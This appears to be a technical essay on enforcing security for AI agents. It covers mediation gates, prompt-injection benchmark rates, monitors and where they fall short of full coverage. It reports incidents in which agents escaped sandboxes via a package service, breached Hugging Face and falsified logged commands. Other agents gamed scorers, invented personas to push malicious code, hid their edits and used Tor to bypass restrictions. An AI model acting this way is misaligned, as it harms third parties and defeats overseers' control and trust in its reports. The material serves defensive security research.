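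The main condition is complete mediation, which means every consequential tool call must go through the gate. Khan considers finding all of these tools in a large codebase the main difficulty of adopting the gate. On Linux, an administrator can have the kernel block every network connection from the tool's process except the one to the gate, so a tool that developers forgot to route through the gate fails with an error instead of acting without approval. Even after approval, a tool confined this way can't contact the outside service directly, so something on the gate's side has to send the request. The network restriction doesn't cover shared files or messages between local programs, which need further kernel restrictions. Khan hasn't built an equivalent for other operating systems.

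SoundGate also depends on keys that stay the same when a framework repeats an action, and on the approver's credentials not having been stolen. If SoundGate goes down, consequential actions stop until it is running again. It can't undo an action it has released.

In 20 τ-bench episodes with immediate approval, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate actions and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, in episodes that lasted more than half a minute. Recording each decision on disk first, so that it survives a crash, takes roughly ten milliseconds. The code that connects a Python tool to the gate is 22 lines long. The core is small enough for people to analyse completely, as Anderson requires. Khan proved the safety properties for a mathematical model of the core and compared that model with the running code over 12 million operations. Random testing and model checking exposed two bugs, one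 of which could have released the same action twice.

Khan argues that a framework can prevent the leak without an external gate, either by making parallel actions wait or by having each action consult a component that the step's own schedule doesn't control. A framework's developers could build in such a component, and three of the frameworks already avoid repeating actions after a pause. Khan favors a separate program for a practical reason, which is that an operator who uses several frameworks can add one gate now instead of waiting for each set of developers to fix theirs. This kind of flaw is easier to repair than a model's susceptibility to planted text, since developers can state exactly what the code should do and test whether it does.

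### What a model can do as an enforcer

The model has the whole conversation, and some rules are hard to interpret without it. For example, whether an action breaks the rule "do not share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive in the task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says formal policy languages can't express this, but a model can apply the rule as written. It can also ask the user to clarify an unclear request, which a network filter can't do.

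Models have also become much better at resisting planted instructions. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's test results for Claude Opus 4.6. A single attack on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, and an attacker with 200 attempts got through 78.6% of the time. That July, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that, without extra safeguards, attacks on browser tasks succeeded in 3.7% of attempts, down from 31.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8. For coding tasks, the rate fell from 7.03% to 0.56%.

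The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlighted an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. Those tests used Anthropic's auto mode, which adds detectors for planted text and a separate classifier that reviews actions. Without those safeguards, attacks on the model in its more robust setting succeeded at least once in 11 of the scenarios.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the test with the most favourable evidence for relying on the model alone. Anthropic commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs, which in July 2026 ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each, using the current versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or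 committing fraud. With no extra safeguard, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the three models Anthropic names, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review of actions, so Anthropic's models did better in this test without a reviewer than OpenAI's model did with one.

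The test didn't include the safeguards in either company's own browser extension, because Trajectory Labs supplied one browser tool for both agents. OpenAI also released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The attacks were tuned against an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, and weren't adapted to the models under test. The test also didn't cover mistakes that agents make without an attacker, such as deleting remote branches after a vague request.

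Results for other attacks are much worse. Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, summarises a July 2026 benchmark of malicious requests written as GitHub issues, the reports and requests that developers file against a project. Across Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code, 66.5% of the malicious requests got past every safeguard. The agent frameworks' own defences rejected none of them, so the models must have made all the rejections. One likely reason for the high rate is that the issue is the agent's assignment, so the model can't reject it merely because it contains instructions and has to judge whether the work itself is harmful.

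### Does a low success rate make a boundary?

After the Opus 5 results, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. His claim is stronger than the conjecture in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. Even if prevention is possible in principle, a low average rate of successful attacks today still leaves several problems.

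Attackers can try more than once. In Anthropic's coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but the attacker got through at least once in 13 of the scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a scenario would have been 1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰, or about 67%, and the attacker would have gotten through in roughly 27 scenarios. The successes were instead concentrated in 13 scenarios, where about 1.7% of attempts succeeded, three times the average. An attacker who can find these weak situations will choose them.

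One attack can also reach many agents. If someone emails the same planted text to 1,000 people whose agents summarise their mail, a success rate of 0.1% would still compromise about one agent.

The rate also depends heavily on the attack. In September 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Fable 5.1 from two tests. In a fixed collection of 1,804 attacks from earlier competitions, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time. The automated attacker in the coding test succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and in 31 of the 40 scenarios. In both tests, a safety filter could pass a request to an older model. Anthropic describes the coding test as deliberately generous to the attacker, who trained on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually have neither advantage. On the same test, the attacker succeeded in only 0.3% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier model,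 so an operator who switches to a newer model could weaken the enforcement even if the rules stay the same.

Outside checks make mistakes too. In one of Anthropic's own studies, the classifier in its auto mode let through 11% of the commands already known to be dangerous. That rate can't be compared directly with the 0.09% from Trajectory Labs, which is the share of attacks that got a model to do something harmful. If a system uses both inside and outside enforcement, an attack has to get past both.

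A second check helps less if it tends to fail on the same attacks as the first. Anthropic's detectors for planted text cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 in the coding test from 7.03% to 2.09%. Against Claude Mythos 5, a more robust model, they made almost no difference, with a rate of 0.45% without them and 0.41% with them. Those rates rest on only around 35 successes each, but they fit the idea that an attack subtle enough to fool a robust model often gets past a detector too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers defeated a model and its guard together. So attackers can exploit the errors of a reviewer that is itself a model, even when it runs in a separate process.

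The reply is weaker against checks that apply fixed rules. Such a check can be wrong too, as the `ping` exception was, but it returns the same result for the same request however the attacker words the surrounding text. People can read the rule, find the hole and close it. After that, repeating the attack doesn't help, and as long as the check itself works, narrowing what a rule permits never reopens something it used to block. Retraining a model offers no such guarantee. However, a fixed rule only helps on the routes it covers. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in 2026, agents under test got around a block on direct internet connections by going through a shared service for downloading software packages.

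## Does an external layer see everything the agent does?

An external layer can enforce a rule only on actions that reach it, so engineers who want complete mediation must first list every route from the agent to whatever they are protecting. This is hard for any large system, and harder when the agent can write and run its own programs, because each new program can use the available routes in a way nobody considered.

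Pirch and colleagues compare an agent's tools to system calls and the program that runs the tools to a kernel. The comparison works well for a tool such as "send email", which does one thing with arguments that a check can inspect. It works less well for a tool that runs shell commands. The kernel carries out each system call itself, but a call to the shell tool starts a program that may make thousands of system calls, none of which go back through the check on tools. Reading the agent's add-on "skills" in advance doesn't solve this, because a skill only describes how to achieve a goal and the model decides at run time which tools to use.

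### One script, two records

Suppose the agent from the branch example writes a short Python script instead of running a git command. The script reads a list of branch names from one file and the user's access token from another, then sends the repository host a request to delete each branch.

| Step | What a check on tool calls receives | What an operating system monitor receives |
|---|---|---|
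| The agent saves the script | The file's name and full text | A write to a file |
| The agent runs it | The command `python cleanup.py` | Python starting with that argument |
| The script reads the list and the token | Nothing | Two files opening, with their names |
| The script sends the deletion requests | Nothing | A connection to the host and some encrypted bytes |
| The script finishes | The printed line "done" | The program exiting |

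The check on tool calls has its best chance at the first step, when it could read the whole script. But the script doesn't contain the branch names, and the file that does could change before the script runs. Other scripts download code or assemble a command from pieces. *AgentSight* argues that static analysis (examining code without running it) can't determine what an agent will do, because the agent generates its code as it works. A check that approves `python cleanup.py` approves whatever that file contains and loads when it runs.

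The operating system monitor would record the file reads and the connection whichever language the agent used. But the record would look much the same if the script had only listed the branches, or if a planted instruction had made the script copy the token to an attacker's repository on the same host. A monitor beneath a virtual machine could cover more, including changes to the kernel, but it would first have to reconstruct the files and programs from raw memory.

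### Counting the paths

Few developers publish a list of the routes their enforcement layer covers. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) gives one for Anima OS, an experimental operating system whose kernel contains a gateway for tool calls. Son put the gateway in the kernel because an agent that shares a process with a safety library can skip the library, replace its functions or change its verdict. Agents run in a sandbox as WebAssembly, a portable program format, and can affect the rest of the system only through functions the kernel offers.

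Son built a test program that lists the paths from agent to system and records how the gateway handles each one. It found 59 paths, and the gateway mediated 43 of them.

| Kind of path | Total | Mediated | Not mediated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions the sandbox offers to agents | 18 | 15 | 3 that only read metadata |
| Registered tools | 20 | 20 | None |
| System calls from ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 2 that only read metadata, 5 that reach no protected resource and 6 that do reach one |

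Son says ten of the 16 unmediated paths need no check because they change nothing or reach nothing that the gateway protects. The other six, `put`, `fetch`, `kv_set`, `kv_get`, `send_msg` and `recv_msg`, are real gaps. Their names suggest that they store data, retrieve it and pass messages, and an attacker might need these operations to get data out. The sandbox should stop a WebAssembly agent from making system calls directly, so the gaps probably matter most for programs that run outside it. Son plans to route all six through the gateway later.

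The first version of the paper claimed "123 paths, 100% mediated". Son withdrew that claim and now claims complete mediation only for the sandbox functions and the tools.

The new figure is 73%, but it is a poor measure of security. Leaving out the ten harmless paths would raise it to 88% without making anyone safer, and an attacker needs only one open path. The figure also gives every path equal weight. One of Son's examples, a tool that runs shell commands, counts as a single path no matter how many things a shell can do.

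The list is more useful than the total because a reader can ask what `send_msg` reaches and whether an agent could get to it. But it includes only the paths Son thought to look for. It covers synchronous calls, where the caller waits for a result, and the test of the 20 tools was a dry run that produced verdicts without running them. Son also assumes that the kernel has no exploitable flaws and that the compiler behind the sandbox isolates agents correctly, but notes that this compiler has had bugs that broke isolation. Son excludes agents that pass data to each other through shared memory.

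The gateway can misjudge even the actions that reach it. One of Son's test cases is a shell loop that hides all the files in a folder by renaming them. The gateway uses a language model to judge whether a call is dangerous, and the model allowed this one as ordinary renaming. But the folder held a website, so the command would have hidden all of the site's files.

### Matching the model's words to the machine's actions

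*AgentSight* describes a tool that tries to join the two records of the branch script. The tool runs on the agent's machine but outside the agent's code, and collects two streams of data. The first is the prompts and replies that pass between the agent and its model. The tool reads these as plain text by attaching probes to the functions that encrypt and decrypt data in libraries such as OpenSSL. The second stream comes from the kernel and includes programs starting, files opening and network connections.

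To link a reply from the model to later events, the tool uses three clues:

- **Ancestry:** the event comes from the agent's process or from a process descended from it.
- **Timing:** the event follows the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** the event involves a file name, web address or command that appeared in the reply.

A second language model then reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

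In one test, the developers asked a coding agent to download and build a C project. The project's README file sent the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction, disguised as a build step, to read the computer's list of user accounts and send it to a collection server. The tool captured 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the agent's stated goal. A log of tool calls might have shown only a script that ran successfully, and a system log might have shown only file and network activity.

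Each clue can fail, though. If the agent schedules a script to run an hour later, the script runs after the time window has closed. If the agent hands the work to a service that was already running, the events come from a process outside its family tree. If a script computes a file name as it runs, the model's reply won't contain that name to match. The tool could also miss the model's traffic if the agent used an encryption library without probes. The whole method depends on the agent not taking over the kernel that supplies the events.

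The published evidence on accuracy is limited to three case studies, only one of which involved an attack, and includes no rate of missed attacks or false alarms. The evidence on speed is clearer. Monitoring slowed the agent by an average of 2.9% across three programming tasks.

The tool's overhead is low partly because it doesn't stop anything. In the test, its record includes the theft itself, so the account list had already left the machine. The second model runs in the background because it is slow and expensive to run. To prevent the theft, the tool would have had to hold the network connection until the second model finished its analysis. If it held every event that might matter, a routine build could take far longer.

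### Why watch a point without blocking it?

A layer may still need information from points where it isn't meant to stop anything. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) therefore separates mediation from enforcement. Mediation means being present at a point, observing what happens and evaluating the policy. Enforcement means acting on the result, for example by blocking, changing or undoing an action.

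For example, a company might forbid an agent to email outsiders after it has read confidential documents. A layer that sees only the agent's emails would have to allow or block all of them. If the layer also sees what the agent reads, even though it never blocks reading, it can apply the company's rule. The same observations provide an audit trail if something goes wrong.

Tallam proposes mediation at seven points: when the agent forms a plan, retrieves context, selects a tool, generates the arguments, commits the action and receives the output, and when the action is recorded for audit. Most existing systems check at the commit, the last moment when stopping an action doesn't require undoing anything. Tallam's proposal goes further than Saltzer and Schroeder's principle, which doesn't cover the steps that lead to an access. It requires the system to be able to intervene at every point, but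 not to block every violation it detects. Tallam argues that indiscriminate blocking would make agents useless.

By this definition, the monitoring in *AgentSight* falls short of mediation, because it has no means of intervening.

The seven points don't by themselves solve the problem of the script, which does all its work between the commit and the output. Tallam's design relies on network, machine, identity and data controls to enforce the central decision during that interval, so its coverage of scripts is only as good as those controls. Tallam supports the coverage claim with an argument about the structure of agents, not a formal proof, and has implemented only the core of the policy engine. Nobody has yet tested the full architecture on a live agent.

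### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access. They needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them a shared internal service to fetch packages. This service was inside the boundary but had wider network access than the agents.

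Starting on July 8, agents exploited a vulnerability in the service to reach the internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they compromised part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through the same service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The service wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate, and the agents could leave messages using only the permissions they needed to install packages. Fixing the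 vulnerability that gave the agents internet access would therefore have left this channel open.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the incident as a failure of complete mediation, since OpenAI restricted the agents' own connections but not the requests the service could make for them. The paper argues that enforcement therefore has to extend to shared services and indirect routes, and that the incident doesn't support the objection that capable agents will eventually escape any container.

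That reply is convincing for the messages between agents, because a careful list of shared services would have exposed the channel. It is weaker for the internet access, which depended on a vulnerability nobody at OpenAI knew about. A list would have helped there only if OpenAI had treated the package service as part of its security apparatus, as Anderson's 1972 report would require, and had planned for it to fail. The paper concedes that large, general-purpose services are hard to validate.

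The incident also shows that monitoring achieves little if nobody acts on what it finds. By OpenAI's account, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had compromised the package service, and it took the service offline. It added restrictions and resumed the tests on July 7, but agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had published its own account. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate was made in hindsight, and responders would still have had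 to stop the run.

Hugging Face had the opposite view of the same events, with a detailed log of the attack's effects but no record of the task behind them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI agents to analyze the log of more than 17,000 events, reconstructing the timeline and identifying the stolen credentials within hours. But when the company published the disclosure, it still didn't know which model had carried out the attack.

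Even the investigators who could read the agents' reasoning disagree somewhat about the agents' goal. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could get passing scores on impossible tasks. METR's team spent six days on site and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

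METR also found evidence against relying on tool-call records alone. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had in places made it look as if they had run a different command from the one they actually ran. All the cases METR saw were small in scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two organisations may be describing different records, but an operator would be safer checking tool-call records against a source the agent can't influence.

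### What a claim of complete mediation should state

Lower layers generally cover more routes but have less information about what each action means. The repository host is an exception for shared branches, because every route to them ends at the host and each request specifies a branch. But the host has no control over files on the user's laptop.

Designers can combine layers so that the lower one blocks routes and the higher one interprets what remains. Khan's SoundGate does this when the kernel blocks a tool's other network connections, so that the tool can reach the network only through the gate. *AgentKernel* works in the other direction by turning a judgement about intent into limits that the kernel enforces.

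Even full coverage would not guarantee that agents stay within their task. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. The sandbox worked as its builders intended, and no agent had to escape it. A monitor on every connection would have recorded these actions, but a rule that permitted internet access would have let them through.

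Developers who claim complete mediation should therefore name the resources the layer protects and the kinds of action it covers. They should list the paths to those resources, explain how they found them, and give a reason for leaving any path unchecked. For each path, they should state whether the layer can stop an action or only record it. They should also identify every service that can act on the agent's behalf and what that service can reach. "No direct internet access" accurately described OpenAI's sandboxes but left out the indirect route that mattered. The company's new rule for high-risk workloads prohibits "direct or transitive" access, which includes access through another service.

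A claim that the layer sees everything should also say when it was checked, because the paths an agent can act through change. Son's system gained four database functions between the two versions of the paper, and each needed a check. OpenAI now recommends that organisations continuously attack their own security boundaries with their own AI agents, since a series of unrelated changes can open a new gap.

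## What mistakes does an isolated layer make for lack of context?

An external layer can receive every action an agent takes and still decide wrongly, because the same action can be authorised in one case and unauthorised in another. Suppose two agents each upload `report.pdf` to the same file-sharing site. The first agent's user asked for the upload. The second agent's user asked only for a summary, and the agent is following an instruction planted in a document. If the layer receives only the file name and the destination, it can't distinguish the two uploads. Any fixed rule must either block both, which falsely refuses the first, or allow both, which misses the violation in the second.

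*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) considers pairs of cases that are equally likely, look identical to the layer and need opposite decisions. On such pairs, any rule is right half the time on average, even one that flips a coin. More computation on the same observations doesn't help, because the layer needs another fact to tell the cases apart.

### The smallest possible number of errors

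Most observations are more informative than that. Let *o* stand for everything the layer observes about an action. Of all the actions that look like *o*, some share is authorised and the rest is not. The best rule makes whichever decision is right more often for that *o*, and is wrong about the minority. Adding up these minorities gives the lowest error rate that any rule can reach:

least error = Σₒ P(o) × min[P(authorised | o), P(unauthorised | o)]

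P(o) is how often the layer observes *o*, and the two terms in brackets are the shares of authorised and unauthorised actions among those cases.

Suppose 950 of 1,000 uploads to one site are authorised. If the layer can't distinguish them, the best rule is to allow them all, which makes 50 errors, or 5%. Now suppose the layer also receives the user's request and can check whether the request named the site.

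| | Authorised | Unauthorised | Best decision | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User named the site | 940 | 5 | Allow | 5 |
| User did not name it | 10 | 45 | Refuse | 10 |
| All uploads | 950 | 50 | | 15 |

The error rate falls to 1.5%. In the five missed violations, the agent might have sent the wrong file to the right site. The ten false refusals might involve users who wanted the upload but described the site differently.

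When authorised and unauthorised actions are equally common, the formula reduces to ½(1 − d), which Choi and colleagues also give, where d is the total variation distance between the observations that the two kinds of action produce. This distance is 0 if both kinds produce each observation equally often and 1 if they have no observations in common.

The formula counts both errors equally, but few operators would. If a missed violation does 20 times as much harm as a false refusal, allowing all the uploads does 50 × 20 = 1,000 units of harm, while refusing them all does 950. Without context, the layer's best option is then to block the site. If it can see the user's request, the harm drops to 5 × 20 + 10 = 110 units. The same lack of context can therefore make a layer too lax or too strict, depending on how much the operator fears a leak.

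### Why a better-informed rule can still do worse

Extra true information can't make the best possible rule worse, because a rule can ignore it. It reduces errors only if it separates out a group of uploads that calls for a decision other than allowing. If the layer had received the file's size instead, and most uploads of every size had been authorised, the best rule would still have allowed everything and made 50 errors.

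Real rules lack this guarantee. Their designers have to guess the proportions or estimate them from examples. The new information may also be false, or it may mislead the model that applies the rule.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) reports results for a monitor called AgentWatcher. When outside text in the agent's context agreed with the user, the monitor flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and 4 of 24 authorised ones, making seven errors in all. When the outside text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48 actions. That produced 24 errors, the same number as a rule that refuses everything would make. The likely reason, as the title suggests, is that text can influence an action without making it unauthorised.

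In a separate test on 200 inputs, turning on the defence cut successful attacks from 16% to zero, but the agent's utility score fell from 60% to 28%. More context has made at least one other classifier of agents' actions less accurate.

### The same permissions with a different history

The layer may lack a fact about the past. In an example from Choi and colleagues, an agent schedules a data export using a permission that the organisation gave to its manager and the manager passed on. The organisation then revokes the manager's permission. If the agent's authority came only through the manager, the layer must refuse the export. If the organisation had also granted the permission to the agent directly, the export may go ahead.

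Before the revocation, both cases would have the same list of who may do what and the same complete map of which people and agents can pass permissions to which others, directly or through intermediaries. A layer that stored only the list or the map would have discarded the fact that distinguishes the two cases, which it needs after the revocation.

Choi and colleagues prove that, for N people and agents below the organisation, a single such map can leave N(N − 1)/2 independent yes-or-no facts open, each of which could decide some later request. With ten people and agents, that is 45 facts. They also show that if each fact is equally likely to be true or false, a layer that retains half of the total information will get at least 11% of randomly chosen questions about these facts wrong.

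The researchers then tested four open-weight models on 16 pairs of histories that needed opposite decisions, counting a pair only if the model got both decisions right. With short extracts of the history, each model got between zero and two pairs right. When the researchers added the correct decision from a trusted source, each got 15 or 16. The second result mostly shows that the models could follow an answer they were given, but it suggests that an operator is better off querying the authoritative record than sending a reviewer a summary of it.

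### The right recipient, the wrong data

A rule that checks only destinations can't stop an agent from sending the wrong file to a permitted recipient. One remedy is to attach labels to data and have the layer check them. In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that does this for agents that delegate work to other agents.

In one paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent delegates the formatting to a worker. A clause planted in the contract instructs the worker to send the contract's restrictive covenants to an outside web address. Before the work starts, a trusted program called the adapter turns the user's task into a grant. The grant specifies its holder, its purpose, the data labels it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times the holder may delegate.

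The monitor sits outside the model and checks each action against a grant. The agent must hold the grant, and the stated purpose must fall within the granted one. The operation, labels and destination must be on the grant's lists. An agent can pass on a narrower grant but never a wider one, and revoking a grant cancels every grant derived from it. The worker's grant permits it to send the formatted text only to the user, so the monitor blocks it from sending the text to the outside address.

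The labels add useful context. In five test cases, a worker tried to send an approved destination data that it had no right to move. A plain list of approved destinations permitted all five attempts, and DelegateGuard refused them all.

However, Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove a limit on this kind of monitor. A grant may permit a destination that outsiders can read, such as a public comment on a code review, and the monitor permits a harmless comment there. If a secret replaces the comment's text while the holder, purpose, operation, labels and destination stay the same, the monitor can't distinguish the two comments, as with the two identical uploads, because its decision doesn't depend on the content or amount of data. It therefore permits the secret too, and an outsider can read it.

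To test the limit, they ran 26 attacks, many of which stayed within the authority that the grant gave, and five legitimate actions.

| Check | Attacks that leaked data (of 26) | Legitimate actions blocked (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| List of permitted destinations | 3 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |
| Content monitor | 0 | 4 |

All three of DelegateGuard's leaks went through public code-review comments. When the researchers treated every legitimate destination as internal, the leaks disappeared. The content monitor stopped every leak but couldn't distinguish a leak from a disclosure that the task required. Its test was also easier than real use, because it searched for a marker that the researchers had planted in the secret, while real secrets can be paraphrased or encoded.

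The proof depends on keeping the labels fixed. If trusted software attached labels that followed each secret everywhere, a secret outside the grant would carry a different label and the monitor could refuse it. In these attacks, the untrusted agent declared its own labels and could leave them off. But even perfect labels wouldn't have helped much with the code review, where the worker's task was both to handle an undisclosed vulnerability and to post a comment.

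The monitor enforces the grant exactly as written, so it also depends on the adapter to describe the task correctly. When the researchers added one outside web address to the grant "for convenience", 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. The monitor blocked all 45 legitimate actions when they left out the permission to transmit data.

### A permitted tool, an unrequested purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a more serious version of this problem in July 2026, when agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. AISI was testing seven models and had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to nine runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs, and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

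The agent that submitted malicious code to an open-source project also made up several people to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Another agent left messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

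Bhushan calls this an authority failure, rather than a containment failure like the one at OpenAI, because no agent broke out of the sandbox. The distinction is useful but not entirely clear-cut, since one of AISI's agents used the anonymity network Tor to get around some of GitHub's own restrictions. The Tor traffic alerted AISI's security team three days after the first unsanctioned action.

A rule that permits all internet access allows both downloading a tool and attacking a stranger's project. Even without context about the exercise, a proxy that decrypted traffic and permitted downloads but not posts should have stopped the code submission and most of the messages. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. So part of the error came from granting broader access than the task required. Blocking posts would be much less useful if the task were to contribute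 code to a public project, because the agent would need to post.

AISI cautions against using the results to estimate rates in ordinary use. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution. AISI also can't be certain that the agents understood they were affecting real people.

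AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened its internet controls, introduced monitoring during each run and changed how it designs evaluations. AISI (2026) wrote in a later analysis of the models' behaviour that the environment has to prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

### One payment split into five

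If a company lets an agent spend up to $100 at a time without approval, the agent can pay a $450 bill in five instalments of $90, and each payment will pass the check. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which three $90 purchases are each under a $100 limit but together exceed a daily limit of $250. The paper compares this to structuring, which means splitting bank transactions to avoid a reporting threshold. An agent could split payments this way without intending to evade the limit.

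An external layer can gather some of the missing context without relying on the agent by keeping a running total of spending. But if $100 remains in the budget and two $90 payments arrive at once, the layer could check both against the same $100 and approve both. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, avoids this by checking and reserving each amount in a single step, during which it processes no other request.

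A layer can enforce a daily limit by tracking the total spent, but it can't distinguish one purchase split into five $90 payments from five unrelated $90 purchases unless it can also check the supplier or the invoice. Even then, a company might have good reason to pay one supplier five times in a day.

Limits on information can fail in the same way. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but the user had consented to only a limited amount in total. With no guard, an agent running Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose reduced this only to 20. A guard that tracked the total eliminated the failures and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. An agent running Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

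The order of events can also hide a violation. In an insurance example from Kurady and colleagues, a manager must review any customer with more than $250,000 in past losses. The first document lists $210,000, so the case passes the check. A second document then adds $75,000, but no step repeats the check. Moving the check to the end would fix this case, but a workflow with several limits may have no single point late enough to check them all.

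Kurady and colleagues also describe a check that relies on a count other components have already reduced. An application starts with four exceptions to the insurer's guidelines, and three are enough to require escalation. Before the check runs, other components correct one exception, merge one with an existing record and dismiss one as immaterial. The check receives a count of one and lets the application through. They propose recomputing the count from the original records. These examples are hypothetical, and they don't show how often such failures happen.

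### Rules that a single run cannot break

For some rules, even a complete record of the agent's run doesn't show whether the agent broke them. Suppose a user allows a scheduling assistant to share when they are free but not why they are busy. The assistant offers slot 10 when a certain busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when it is a confidential interview. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both cases, so neither offer breaks a rule on its own. But the choice depends on information the assistant wasn't supposed to use, and someone who knew the pattern could infer why the user is busy.

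Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect none of these violations. The rule concerns pairs of runs, so any single run complies with it, and flagging one would be a false alarm. They extend the argument to agents that behave randomly. For any one observation, they can construct a safe agent and a leaky agent that could both have produced it, so a monitor with only that observation must treat the two alike.

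Nine models also judged the scheduling case in ten variations, three times each. When they judged one action at a time, eight approved every step in all 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in three trials, but it also blocked one in a harmless control. When the models could compare both runs, eight detected the violation every time, and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17 of 30 trials.

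The theorem follows almost directly from how Pandey and colleagues define the rule, so its practical importance depends on whether agents leak information this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't in 80 trials. An operator who is still worried can accept some false alarms or compare runs, live or in a later audit. A simpler option in this case is to have the assistant write its reply from the free and busy times alone, so the reason can't affect the reply.

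### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, helps identify the facts needed for a good decision about disclosure. Under this theory, the norms of a setting determine whether a flow of information is appropriate. A norm has five parts: the sender's role, the recipient's role, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, the condition under which the information passes, such as consent or confidentiality.

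*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* gives the example of medical information that is appropriate for a health app but not for a restaurant-booking service. A rule against sending medical information to restaurants would prevent that disclosure, but it would also stop an agent from mentioning a nut allergy when the user had asked it to. The sender, recipient, subject and type of information would be the same in both cases, and only the transmission principle, the terms on which the information is shared, would differ. A network filter that checks destinations has just one of these five parts, the recipient.

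*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* argues that deterministic enforcement and context-aware rules are useful only together. Enforcement without context can keep an agent away from an unapproved service but can't stop it from oversharing with an approved one. Context-aware rules are only instructions that the agent may ignore unless something enforces them. The paper proposes turning these rules into a function that an external component runs on every transfer. The function would take the sender, the recipient, the task and the data's labels, and return a decision.

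"Only in combination" is too strong. A fixed rule against deleting the main branch works without context, and some models resist nearly all planted instructions in tests with no external check. The weaker claim that neither half is enough alone for disclosures that depend on the situation is more convincing. The DelegateGuard experiment supports this, since the check on authority let leaks through and the check on content blocked legitimate work. But that experiment didn't test the two checks together, and the networking proposal is a reference design without test results. The function would also depend on the quality of its labels and its description of the task, and some of that context would come from the agent.

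### Can anyone check the decision afterwards?

The upload example assumed that someone could count the errors. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) argues that errors about rules can be counted but errors about intent cannot. A system can predict whether a payment will stay within budget and later confirm that it did. It can also estimate whether the user wanted the payment, but it can never confirm this, because the evidence is in the user's mind. User feedback is a poor substitute, since it is influenced by the outcome and measures what users will tolerate. An operator deciding how cautious a layer should be therefore has no confirmed answers against which to check its judgments of intent.

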